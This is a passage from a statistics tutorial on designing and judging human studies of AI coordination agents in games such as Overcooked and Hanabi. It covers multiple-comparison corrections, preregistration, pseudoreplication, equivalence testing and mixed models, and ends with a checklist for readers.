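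The procedure that gives this extra power also makes each result depend partly on the others. Without the three weakest rivals in the study, the threshold for the same p-value of 0.032 would have been 0.025, and the result would not have been significant. Adding weak rivals can therefore make it easier to claim a win over a strong one, so the procedure is a poor choice for a paper's main result.

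The false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false positives, is more useful for screening. Wason and Robertson describe 100 ineffective treatments and 5 effective ones, each tested at the 5% level with 80% power. About five ineffective treatments and four effective ones will pass, so more than half the apparent successes are false. A research group that screens many versions of an agent before a larger study may accept a few false leads if it controls their share. Wason and Robertson prefer the family-wise error rate when the aim is to pick a single best treatment.

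### The cost in participants

A stricter threshold requires more people for the same power. A larger value, such as 2.58 for five tests under Bonferroni, replaces 1.96 in the basic formula. The table shows the effect on the earlier plan, in which 62 people play four episodes with each of two agents and the target gap is 0.3.

| Tests | Sample relative to one test | People for 80% power | Power with 62 people |
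|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 91 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 104 | 51% |
| 15 | 1.8 | 111 | 46% |
| 45 | 2.1 | 131 | 33% |

The first few tests increase the required sample the most. Going from one test to five adds 29 people, while going from 15 to 45 adds only 20. Dunnett's test needs slightly fewer people, 88 instead of 91 for five comparisons. The proportional increase is smaller with fewer comparisons. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives a worked example from medicine in which a Dunnett correction for two treatments raised the sample from 234 patients per group to 274, an increase of 17%.

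These figures are for the power to detect each difference separately. MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* explains that power can be defined in other ways when a study has several tests, and that these definitions can lead to quite different sample sizes.

A paper may claim that its agent beats all five rivals. That claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the researchers make it only when all five tests are significant, because one lucky result isn't enough. But if the true gap is 0.3 against every rival, with 62 people each test has 80% power, while the chance that all five are significant is only about 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 95 people, slightly more than a Bonferroni correction requires.

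### Naming one comparison in advance

Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by choosing a primary comparison, the one test that the main claim will depend on. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a cancer drug that researchers compared with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for a measure of how well patients could function. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten tests gives 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had named that measure as primary before collecting the data, 0.007 would have needed no correction.

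In a cooking study, the primary comparison could be between the new method and the strongest rival, with the score averaged over both layouts. This test keeps the full 5% significance level and the 62-person sample. It replaces two of the original 45 tests, and the other 43 become secondary. The researchers can correct those for multiple comparisons as a group or report their results as suggestions for later work.

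Testing in a fixed sequence lets researchers make more than one claim without lowering the significance threshold. They choose the order of the comparisons before seeing the scores and test each at 5%, but they must stop at the first result that isn't significant. With the p-values above, testing from the weakest rival to the strongest gives four significant results, while starting with MEP gives none. The order therefore has to reflect what the researchers most want to know.

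Averaging the seven survey ratings into one, after reversing the scores for unfavourable statements, often helps. This leaves five rating tests instead of 35. If the answers have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and all show the same gap, the average needs only 57% of the participants that a single question would. Testing the seven questions separately with a Bonferroni correction needs 1.6 times as many as a single question. However, an average can hide real differences between the ratings, such as when an agent adapts well but annoys people.

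The primary measure also has to match the claim. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, recruited 36 students, including five for a pilot, to play with four agents. They recorded scores and also counted "constructive interdependencies", moments when one player's action enables a useful action by the other, such as passing an onion that ends up in a soup. In Forced Coordination, teams with more of these interdependencies also scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where either player can cook alone, the correlation was only 0.19. Using the Counter Circuit score as the primary measure would therefore show which team cooks most, but little about which agent works best with its partner.

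### Choices that don't look like tests

A paper that reports a single test can still have a multiple-testing problem if its researchers chose that test after seeing the results. For example, they might report only the layout that most favours their method. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, COLE had the highest average score in Counter Circuit, with 76 points to 41 for HSP, an agent trained with partners that have varied hidden preferences. In Forced Coordination, HSP led by 61 to 57. Researchers could name either agent as the best by reporting only one of these layouts. If two methods are equal and researchers report only the most favourable of five layouts, the chance of a significant result for their own method rises from 2.5% to about 12%.

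Switching between scores and preferences after seeing both has a similar effect, nearly doubling the chance of a false result in the new method's favour if the two measures are unrelated. Researchers can also choose the measure in simulations. Wang and colleagues, for example, rate an agent by how close it comes to the best possible teammate for each simulated partner, instead of by average score. Both measures are reasonable, so a researcher could easily justify whichever gave the better result.

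Choosing the best training seed can make one of two equally good methods look better. If the seed variance is 0.05, as in the earlier examples, and a group trains three agents with its own method and keeps the best, that agent will on average be 0.19 better than a typical one, almost two thirds of the target gap of 0.3. Giving every method the same number of attempts cancels most of this advantage, though methods whose results vary more between seeds still gain more. Researchers should also choose the agent using different data from the final test. Otherwise they will partly be selecting the agent that happened to be paired with the best players.

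Adding participants until the result is significant is an unplanned version of the sequential designs described earlier. Pawitan and Sjölander consider a scientist who tests 100 people and plans to add 100 more if the result isn't significant. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the tests at 100 and 200 people both need a threshold of 2.18 standard errors. A result of 2.10 from the first 100 people is therefore not significant, even if the scientist never recruits the second group. The same result would have been significant if the scientist had not planned to add more people.

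Multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs few tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, revisit the claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which had a p-value of 0.015. The survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale in several waves, and they count 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would require a p-value below 0.0025.

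### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before collecting data. For a cooking study, the plan would name the primary comparison, the layouts, the measure and the number of people. It would also set the exclusion rules and state how the researchers will choose the trained agents and correct for any other tests. MDRC's *Estimating Statistical Power When Using Multiple Testing Procedures* also recommends specifying every test and the correction beforehand.

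Researchers who preregister their tests still need to correct for multiple comparisons. If they register 45 tests and run all 45 at the 5% level, the family-wise error rate is the same as it would be without registration. Registration does let readers count the tests and see whether a "pilot" was really a first study that failed.

Plans sometimes have to change, for instance when a layout has a bug. The FDA accepts changes made before the analysis if the multiple-testing correction still covers every test. Researchers can also explore the data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory. In a draft of its guidance, quoted by RAPS, the FDA described such analyses of failed trials as useful for generating hypotheses but not definitive.

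*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) makes registration part of the test. Agents play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Their partners are human proxies, which are models trained on more than 100,000 two-player and about 46,500 three-player games between people. The organisers keep these proxies on their own server. A research group must register to get a private key, which allows one run of exactly 1,000 games, and the result goes on a public leaderboard.

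This prevents a group from training its agent on the test partners, repeating a disappointing run with the same key or adding games until its agent moves ahead. The group could still register many versions of an agent, but readers would see the results of every version.

The leaderboard gives both the mean and the median score, out of a maximum of 25. In the two-player game, Fictitious Co-Play has a mean of 14.01 and a median of 16. Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, has a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19. The means are almost equal but the medians are three points apart, largely because three mistakes reduce a game's score to zero. Researchers writing about either method could choose the measure that favors it unless they had named one beforehand.

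The organisers also used different numbers of seeds for the existing methods they tested. For each of three methods, they trained agents from three seeds and kept the agent that best predicted human moves in validation games, which were separate from the test games. They saw little difference between seeds. They used only one seed for Fictitious Co-Play because each agent requires 144 saved partners, so its result may not be typical of the method.

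This design would be difficult to copy with real people, since nobody can keep the same group of participants available for every study. A shared platform could still require a registered plan before it opened recruitment, and publish the result of every study it hosted.

### The case against routine correction

Some researchers think correction does more harm than good. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (Rothman, 1990) argues that it reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. Correction also treats chance as the default explanation for everything in the data, which Rothman considers a strange starting point for studying a world full of real relationships. He thinks scientists should follow up promising leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

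Another objection is that nobody can say exactly which tests belong together. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine sharing a single measure from the cancer drug study with another group. That group runs one test and finds a significant effect, but the original researchers, who correct for ten tests, do not find one in the same data. By the same logic, a researcher could avoid correction by splitting one study into ten papers.

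Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that correction doesn't assume every effect is zero. Two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the chance of at least one false positive. He argues that researchers should recruit more people to avoid missing real effects, rather than accept more false positives. Frane agrees that deciding how to group tests requires judgement, but points out that choosing a sample size or the smallest difference of interest does too. He also found nine medical papers that used the same sentence, word for word, to excuse uncorrected tests by citing Rothman.

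Molloy and colleagues take a position between the two. They would group tests that support the same claim, such as tests of several doses of one drug, and leave tests of unrelated drugs uncorrected even when the drugs share a control group. A typical cooking study has the reverse design, with one new treatment and several controls. All five comparisons can support the claim that the new method is an improvement, so by this reasoning they would be grouped. Rothman's argument is more convincing for exploratory work, such as looking through 35 ratings for ideas about what to improve.

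Gelman and colleagues object for a different reason. They doubt that two methods are ever exactly equal, and worry more about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. They recommend using a multilevel model instead of raising the threshold. The model pulls each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when estimates are noisy and true differences between groups are small.

Suppose a new method leads its rival by 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 soups on five layouts, each with a standard error of 0.3. The largest gap is three standard errors from zero and would pass even a Bonferroni correction. A simple version of the calculation has three steps:

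1. The average gap is 0.4 soups, and the five gaps have a variance of 0.10.
2. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.3², or 0.09, which leaves only 0.01 for real differences between layouts.
3. Each layout's own result therefore gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%, and the average gets the rest. The estimate for the first layout falls from 0.9 to 0.45 soups.

The method still has a clear average lead, but there is little reason to think the first layout is special. Five layouts give only a rough estimate of how much they really differ, and a full Bayesian model accounts for that uncertainty.

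Gelman and colleagues compared a multilevel model with ordinary tests in 1,000 simulations of a coaching programme in eight schools, where the true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary tests of all 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Of the significant differences each method found, 63% were in the right direction for the ordinary tests and 89% for the multilevel model.

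A multilevel model suits layouts better than rival agents or survey questions. In its simplest form, the model assumes that nobody knows beforehand which effects will be larger, but researchers usually expect their agent to beat self-play by more than it beats MEP. Scores and frustration ratings measure different things, so there is no obvious average to pull them towards. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases require a more elaborate model. A cooking study can use a multilevel model for the gaps across layouts and still need Holm's or Dunnett's procedure for the comparisons with rival agents.

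## Analysing the data and judging a reported result

Correcting for multiple tests helps only if each p-value is right. A p-value can be badly wrong when an analysis uses the number of games as its sample size instead of the number of people, and readers can often spot this from the numbers in a paper.

### Counting games as if they were people

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of the same person or agent as independent data. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) gives an example in which ten rats, some treated and some not, take a coordination test on three consecutive days. The researchers report t = 2.1 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = .045. They got 28 by taking the 30 measurements and subtracting 2, one for each group average. They should have subtracted 2 from the number of rats, which gives 8 degrees of freedom, and the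 same t then gives p = .069.

The standard error is usually wrong too, because measurements of the same rat resemble each other. In a study where each person plays with only one agent, the design effect shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of games per person, and ρ is the correlation between two games by the same person. Dividing the number of games by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent games. If 60 people play five games each, the 300 games are equivalent to 300 independent games when ρ is 0, 100 when it is 0.5, and 60 when it is 1, because each person's later games add no information when ρ is 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of adjustment for tests of language models and describes it as a "sliding scale" between these extremes.

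Ignoring the correlation produces false positives. If one person plays ten games with agent A, another plays ten with agent B, and ρ is 0.3, a t-test on the 20 scores will find a difference between two equally good agents 37% of the time, according to Lazic's figures. More games per person make this worse. Lazic also checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it but gave too little information to tell.

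### The degrees of freedom in the first Overcooked study

In the human study by Carroll and colleagues, each person played five games with the same kind of agent, and this mistake is most harmful in that design. The main result, F(2,224) = 6.49 after removing uncooperative games, came from a model that included the layout and the "player index", which in Overcooked normally means which of the two cooks the person controls.

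The degrees of freedom show that the model had no separate term for each person. Five games each from 60 people would make 300 games. With such a term, subtracting 60 for the people and 4 for the differences among layouts would leave 236 degrees of freedom, but the test on all the data has 250. The main test, which was run after the removals, should have at most 195 but has 224. The analysis therefore seems to have treated games as independent. The people are the independent units because each person met only one kind of agent, and 60 people in three groups leave 57 degrees of freedom.

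How much this matters depends on ρ, which the paper doesn't report. The 224 degrees of freedom imply about 232 games, or 3.9 per person. Dividing F by the design effect and using 57 degrees of freedom gives a rough idea of what a better analysis might have found:

| Correlation between a person's games | Design effect after removals | p after removals | p with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, games independent | 1 | .002 | .02 |
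| 0.1 | 1.3 | .01 | .05 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | .04 | .14 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | .08 | .22 |

This illustration uses assumed correlations and is not a reanalysis. The main result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.37. The variances assumed in the earlier sample-size table imply a correlation of 0.38 between games on the same layout. The correlation is probably lower between games on five different layouts, so the result may or may not be significant.

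A p-value of .08 would not have shown that the agents were equally good. Later evidence from Strouse and colleagues partly supports the original finding. They also found that training against a behaviour-cloned model of a human beat self-play, but they found no clear advantage over population training.

### Repeated games when everyone plays every agent

In a within-participant study, one person's games with the same agent are not independent evidence about that agent. The cause is participant-by-method variation rather than skill. A person who works badly with agent A will tend to do so in all their games with A.

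The same formula still works if ρ is the correlation between a person's repeated differences between the two agents. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it this way to language models answering the same questions. With the variances assumed earlier (0.1 for participant-by-method variation and 1 for episode noise), ρ is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. If everyone plays eight games with each agent, the design effect is about 1.6, and a test that treats the games as independent has a false positive rate of about 13% instead of 5%.

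Biologists have disagreed about whether repeated measurements of the same animal are independent. In one experiment, each mouse received each of two treatments twice, and Stanley Lazic and colleagues argued that the four measurements per mouse were independent. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* replies that they can't all count as independent if the aim is to learn about mice in general, because two responses to the same treatment share that mouse's genes, age and environment. In studies of AI agents, researchers can treat one player's games as independent if they only want to know which agent suits that player, but published comparisons of agents are nearly always about players in general.

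The correction makes little practical difference when effects are large. Under the variances above, Strouse and colleagues' t-value for Fictitious Co-Play's lead over behaviour cloning would fall from 7.8 to a little under 7 if the analysis allowed for participant-by-method variation.

### P-values too small for 40 people

The human study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* tested a method called GOAT. During training, an adversary searches a generative model of partners for those with the largest gap between their score with a copy of themselves and their score with the agent. The generative model stays fixed, so the adversary can't produce partners that sabotage the game.

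Each of the 40 participants played one round with GOAT and one with each of five rivals. The paper compares GOAT with each rival on each layout using t-tests:

| Rival | p on Counter Circuit | p on Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| MEP | 1.0 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
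| GAMMA trained on MEP partners | 0.349 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A t-test on 40 people could hardly produce the smallest of these p-values. A paired test would need a mean difference about 39,000 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. An unpaired test with 40 scores for each method would need means nearly 400 standard deviations apart. Scores that move in steps of 10 or 20 points can't give such results unless almost everyone has the same score. Even the largest of the eight tiny p-values, 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, would need a mean paired difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a cooking study.

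If two methods differed by two standard deviations, it would take roughly 600 independent scores per method to reach a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸⁰. That is 15 games per person with each agent, but each person played only one game with each. The analysis may have treated smaller pieces of a game, such as time steps, as separate observations, or there may have been a mistake in the calculation. The paper doesn't give the degrees of freedom, which would have helped to show what the test counted as one observation.

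The finding may still be right. GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method on Multi-strategy Counter. If the standard deviation of scores was half the average, the effect size would be about 0.76, and an unpaired test with 40 games per method would give a p-value of about .001. But an even split of the rounds would leave only 20 games per method on that layout, and p would then be about .02, above the paper's threshold of .005 for ten comparisons.

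The printed 1.0 is also odd because an ordinary t-test gives exactly 1 only when the two averages are identical. The Bonferroni correction gives 1.0 more often, because software usually multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. If the table's values are already corrected, the 1.0 could stand for any original p-value of .1 or more, and the 0.349 was originally .035. Applying the .005 threshold as well would then correct the values twice, though this would not change which results in the table are significant.

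### Why a non-significant result is not equivalence

A large p-value can mean either that two methods perform similarly or that the study measured the difference between them too imprecisely to detect it. The GOAT paper nevertheless calls GOAT "statistically equivalent" to MEP and GAMMA on Counter Circuit because the p-values were .349 and 1.0.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based this claim on a non-significant result. Schmidt, Heimel and Cui (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, describe a drug trial that reported no increase in serious bleeding in one group of patients, although the data were compatible with an increase of 87%.

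An equivalence test reverses the usual question. The researchers first choose a bound, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then try to rule out any gap beyond it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the bound before seeing the data, for example 10 points (half a soup) in either direction.
2. Test whether the gap is above −10 points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
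3. Test whether the gap is below +10 points in the same way.
4. Conclude that the methods are equivalent within 10 points only if both tests are significant.

The GOAT study doesn't report a standard error for the gap, so this example uses the 6.3 points from the earlier illustration, in which 40 people played one game with each of two agents. A p-value of .349 then corresponds to a gap of 6 points. The first test gives t = (6 + 10)/6.3 = 2.5 and p = .008. The second gives t = (6 − 10)/6.3 = −0.6 and p = .26, so the study can't rule out a gap of more than 10 points, or half a soup. If the original p-value was .035, the gap was nearly 14 points, which is outside the 10-point margin and makes it hard to call the agents equivalent.

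A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer more quickly. The methods are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the bounds. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. Here it runs from about −5 to 17 points. If the same people had played eight games with each agent, the standard error would have been 3.7. A gap of 2 points would then have given an interval from −4 to 8, which is inside the bounds.

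Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a difference can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. Combining the usual test with an equivalence test therefore gives four possible results:

| Gap in points | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 10 points? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
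| 6 | 6.3 | No | No | The study can't tell |
| 2 | 3.7 | No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 5 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| 15 | 5.0 | Yes | No | There is a difference, and it may matter |

Showing that two methods are equivalent usually takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of the same size. Ruling out gaps of 0.3 in both directions takes 67 people if the methods are truly equal, compared with 62 in the earlier plan to detect such a gap. If the true gap is 0.1, it takes 109, because the true gap is then only 0.2 from one of the bounds.

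Researchers sometimes need to show only that an agent isn't worse by more than the bound, for example to argue that one trained with Zhang and colleagues' Cross-Environment Co-Play can replace several single-kitchen agents. This takes a single one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, and 49 people would be enough if performance is equal.

An equivalence bound deserves suspicion when a paper doesn't explain it. If theory and practice offer no guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is easy to calculate, but it gives smaller studies a looser bound. With 15 people and one game per agent, the bound would be about 1.3 soups, and few people would consider two agents equivalent if one delivered an extra soup every minute.

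Campos and Adorno used a Bayesian version of the idea in their study of communication. They set a range of differences too small to matter and accepted "no effect" only if the 95% most credible values all lay inside it. If only some did, they treated the data as insufficient.

### Paired and unpaired tests

In their human study, Zhang and colleagues used a paired test for the ratings but Welch's t-test for the scores. Welch's t-test ignores the pairing and so wastes information, which is a less dangerous mistake than treating the data as if they held more information than they do.

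The advantage of a paired test depends on r, the correlation between people's scores with the two agents. If the scores are equally variable, the paired standard error is √(1 − r) times the unpaired one. The table shows what this means for 36 people, about as many as played on each layout, when the true gap is half the standard deviation of single scores:

| r | Power of the paired test | Power of Welch's test | False positives with Welch's test |
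|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 56% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 56% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 57% | Under 1% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 59% | Under 0.1% |

A paired test is much more precise than an unpaired one when people's scores with the two agents are strongly related. When the scores are unrelated, it is slightly worse because it has fewer degrees of freedom. The variances assumed earlier give a correlation of about 0.3, so pairing needs about 30% fewer people for the same precision. If the correlation were negative, with the people who do best with one agent doing worst with the other, Welch's test would give too many false positives, but a negative correlation is unlikely because people differ in general skill.

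Zhang and colleagues report that their method scored significantly higher than every rival. Their choice of Welch's test doesn't cast doubt on this result, because it probably made the difference harder to detect. The choice matters more when a study with this design reports no difference, since a paired analysis of the same games might have found one.

A similar example comes from tests of language models, where questions take the place of people. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 questions. An analysis that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave F = 2.90 and p = .013. Accounting for the questions raised F to 4.45 and lowered p to .0005.

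Zhang and colleagues also limited the influence of any one training seed. They trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each game, so each agent played with only four or five people per layout. This matters because results from games with the same agent are correlated, just as results from the same person are. With a seed variance of 0.05, the design effect from the agents is about 1.15 once skill has been removed. If a single agent had played with all 36 people, the design effect would have been 2.5.

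### One model for the whole study

The mixed model used earlier to simulate a study can also account for layouts and practice. For a study in which everyone plays several games with every method, a good starting point in the statistical language R is:

```
score ~ method * layout + game_number
        + (1 | person) + (1 | person:method) + (1 | agent)
```

The first line contains the averages to estimate. "method * layout" gives each method its own average on each layout, and "game_number" allows for steady practice. The second line describes the variation:

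- "(1 | person)" covers general skill and does the work of pairing.
- "(1 | person:method)" covers participant-by-method variation, so that repeated games with one method don't count as independent.
- "(1 | agent)" covers differences between training seeds, as in the simulation.

Each agent needs its own label in the data file. If every method's agents are labelled 1 to 5, the software will treat agent 1 from self-play and agent 1 from MEP as the same agent. With R's default settings, the main "method" result is the gap between methods on the first layout only. Researchers who want the average gap over all layouts have to calculate it separately, for example by comparing estimated marginal means, which are the averages the model predicts for each method. They can then apply Holm's procedure to the comparisons.

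The layouts are fixed effects in this model because researchers usually choose a few particular kitchens, so the conclusion applies only to those kitchens. To generalise to other kitchens, a study needs many layouts and should treat them as a sample, as it does people and agents.

A model that looks sophisticated can still lose precision if it leaves out a term. When Mandujano Reyes included a term for the subject of each question but not for the question itself, the standard error of a comparison was .0157, about what it would have been without pairing. Adding the question term lowered it to .0130. A cooking study would lose precision in the same way if its model had a term for layouts but not for people.

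### When the model fails

A mixed model may fail to converge, or it may report a singular fit, in which one or more kinds of variation are estimated as exactly zero. With few people or agents, a zero may only mean that the data were too limited to estimate the variation. For example, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to simulated data that were clustered, but the model estimated no clustering and so reduced to an ordinary regression.

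The following order of repairs keeps the most important protections:

1. Check the labels, and try another fitting algorithm.
2. Replace complicated terms with simpler ones. With six methods, letting every gap vary freely between people, as "(method | person)" does, requires 21 variances and covariances. The two person terms in the model above require two variances.
3. If each person played only one game per method, remove "(1 | person:method)". The remaining noise already includes this variation.
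4. If the model still fails, average each person's games with each method, subtract one average from the other, and run a paired t-test on the differences.

The last step is old-fashioned but hard to get wrong. It gives one number per person, so games can't be counted as separate people. It loses very little information when everyone has played the same number of games. But it ignores variation between agents, so its conclusion applies only to the agents in the study. A rough check on the method is to subtract each person's average from their scores, average the results for each agent, and compare the agents' averages between the two methods. With five seeds per method, this test has only 8 degrees of freedom, which fairly reflects how few agents there were.

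Another option is a bootstrap, which draws people at random from the study, some more than once, and keeps all of each person's games together. It recalculates the gap, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Resampling single games would bring back pseudoreplication. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters for the same reason.

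### Soup counts and ratings

A linear model is usually good enough for soup counts when pairs deliver several soups per game and the study has a few dozen people, because the averages then follow a bell curve quite closely. It works less well when many games end with zero or one soup.

The textbook model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that the variance equals the average, which at 3.4 soups per game means a standard deviation of 1.8. If the true noise within a person's games is 1.2 soups, as in the earlier example, Poisson standard errors will be about 50% too large. Differences between people have the opposite effect, so a count model still needs the person and agent terms, and it should estimate the variance from the data. If many pairs get stuck at zero, it is more informative to model separately whether they deliver any soup and how many they deliver if they do.

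A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The computer randomly swaps or keeps the labels of the two methods for each person, then recalculates the gap between the methods. If fewer than 5% of several thousand such shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, the difference is significant. Each swap has to apply to all of a person's games at once.

Ratings need more care, because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Campos and Adorno cite research which found that treating such answers as ordinary numbers can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse their apparent direction. They used an ordinal model, which assumes that each person has an opinion on a continuous scale and that four thresholds divide that scale into the five possible answers.

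The agent that people like more on average can get the lower average rating if opinions of it are more divided. Suppose the thresholds between ratings are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Opinions of agent A average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while opinions of agent B average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2. The scale stops at 5, so people who like B very much can't rate it any higher, but people who dislike it can still answer 1 or 2. The average rating is then 4.2 for A and 4.0 for B, although more than half the people give B the top mark and only 27% give it to A. Readers can't see this from the averages alone, so a paper should show how many people chose each answer.

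The paired Wilcoxon test that Zhang and colleagues used is a reasonable, simple choice when each person gives one rating per method. An ordinal mixed model is better when people rate the same agent several times.

### Power calculated after the study

When a result isn't significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power by treating the observed gap as the true one. Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen (2023), in *The corruption of power*, describe this as an old habit that people use to blame a non-significant result on a small sample. The calculation can't support that claim, because it only expresses the p-value in another form:

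| p-value | Power calculated from the observed gap |
|---|---|
| .50 | 10% |
| .30 | 18% |
| .10 | 38% |
| .05 | 50% |
| .01 | 73% |
| .001 | 91% |

A result with p = .05 is exactly at the threshold for significance. If the true difference equals the observed one, about half of all repetitions of the study will be significant. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, whatever the sample size.

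Schmidt and colleagues give two medical results that have the same p-value (.71) and the same observed power (7%) but support different conclusions. In the first, the data are compatible with anything from a 61% reduction in risk to a 91% increase, so the study shows very little. In the second, the range is from a 1% reduction to a 1% increase, which rules out any important effect.

It is still useful to calculate a finished study's power to detect the smallest difference of interest, because that difference doesn't come from the study's result. But the confidence interval is a better guide to what the study found.

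### A checklist for readers

These checks need only a published paper and a calculator.

1. Find the number of people behind the comparison you care about. Divide the total by the number of layouts or groups if each person saw only one.
2. Compare the degrees of freedom with the number of people. A paired t-test should have one fewer than the number of people, and a comparison of separate groups should have the number of people minus the number of groups. Mixed models can differ from this, but if the number is far larger, look for a term for each person.
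3. Be suspicious of extremely small p-values. With 40 people, a paired test needs a gap of nearly two standard deviations to reach 10⁻¹⁴.
4. Find out what the ± sign means. If it is a standard error, check whether it is plausible for the number of games and the size of one soup.
5. See whether the test used the pairing when everyone played every agent. If not, a significant result is probably safe, but a non-significant one may have been avoidable.
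6. Count the trained agents per method. If there was only one, the result is about that agent.
7. Count the comparisons, including layouts and survey questions that the abstract leaves out. Check whether the researchers named the main one in advance and whether the printed p-values are already corrected.
8. Look for the number of games removed for each agent, and for the result with those games included.
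9. If the paper says that two methods perform equally well, look for a bound and a 90% interval that lies inside it.
10. Work out the smallest gap that would have been significant, which is about twice the standard error. If the reported gap is only slightly larger, expect the true one to be smaller.
11. Convert the gap into soups per game and decide whether it would matter to you.
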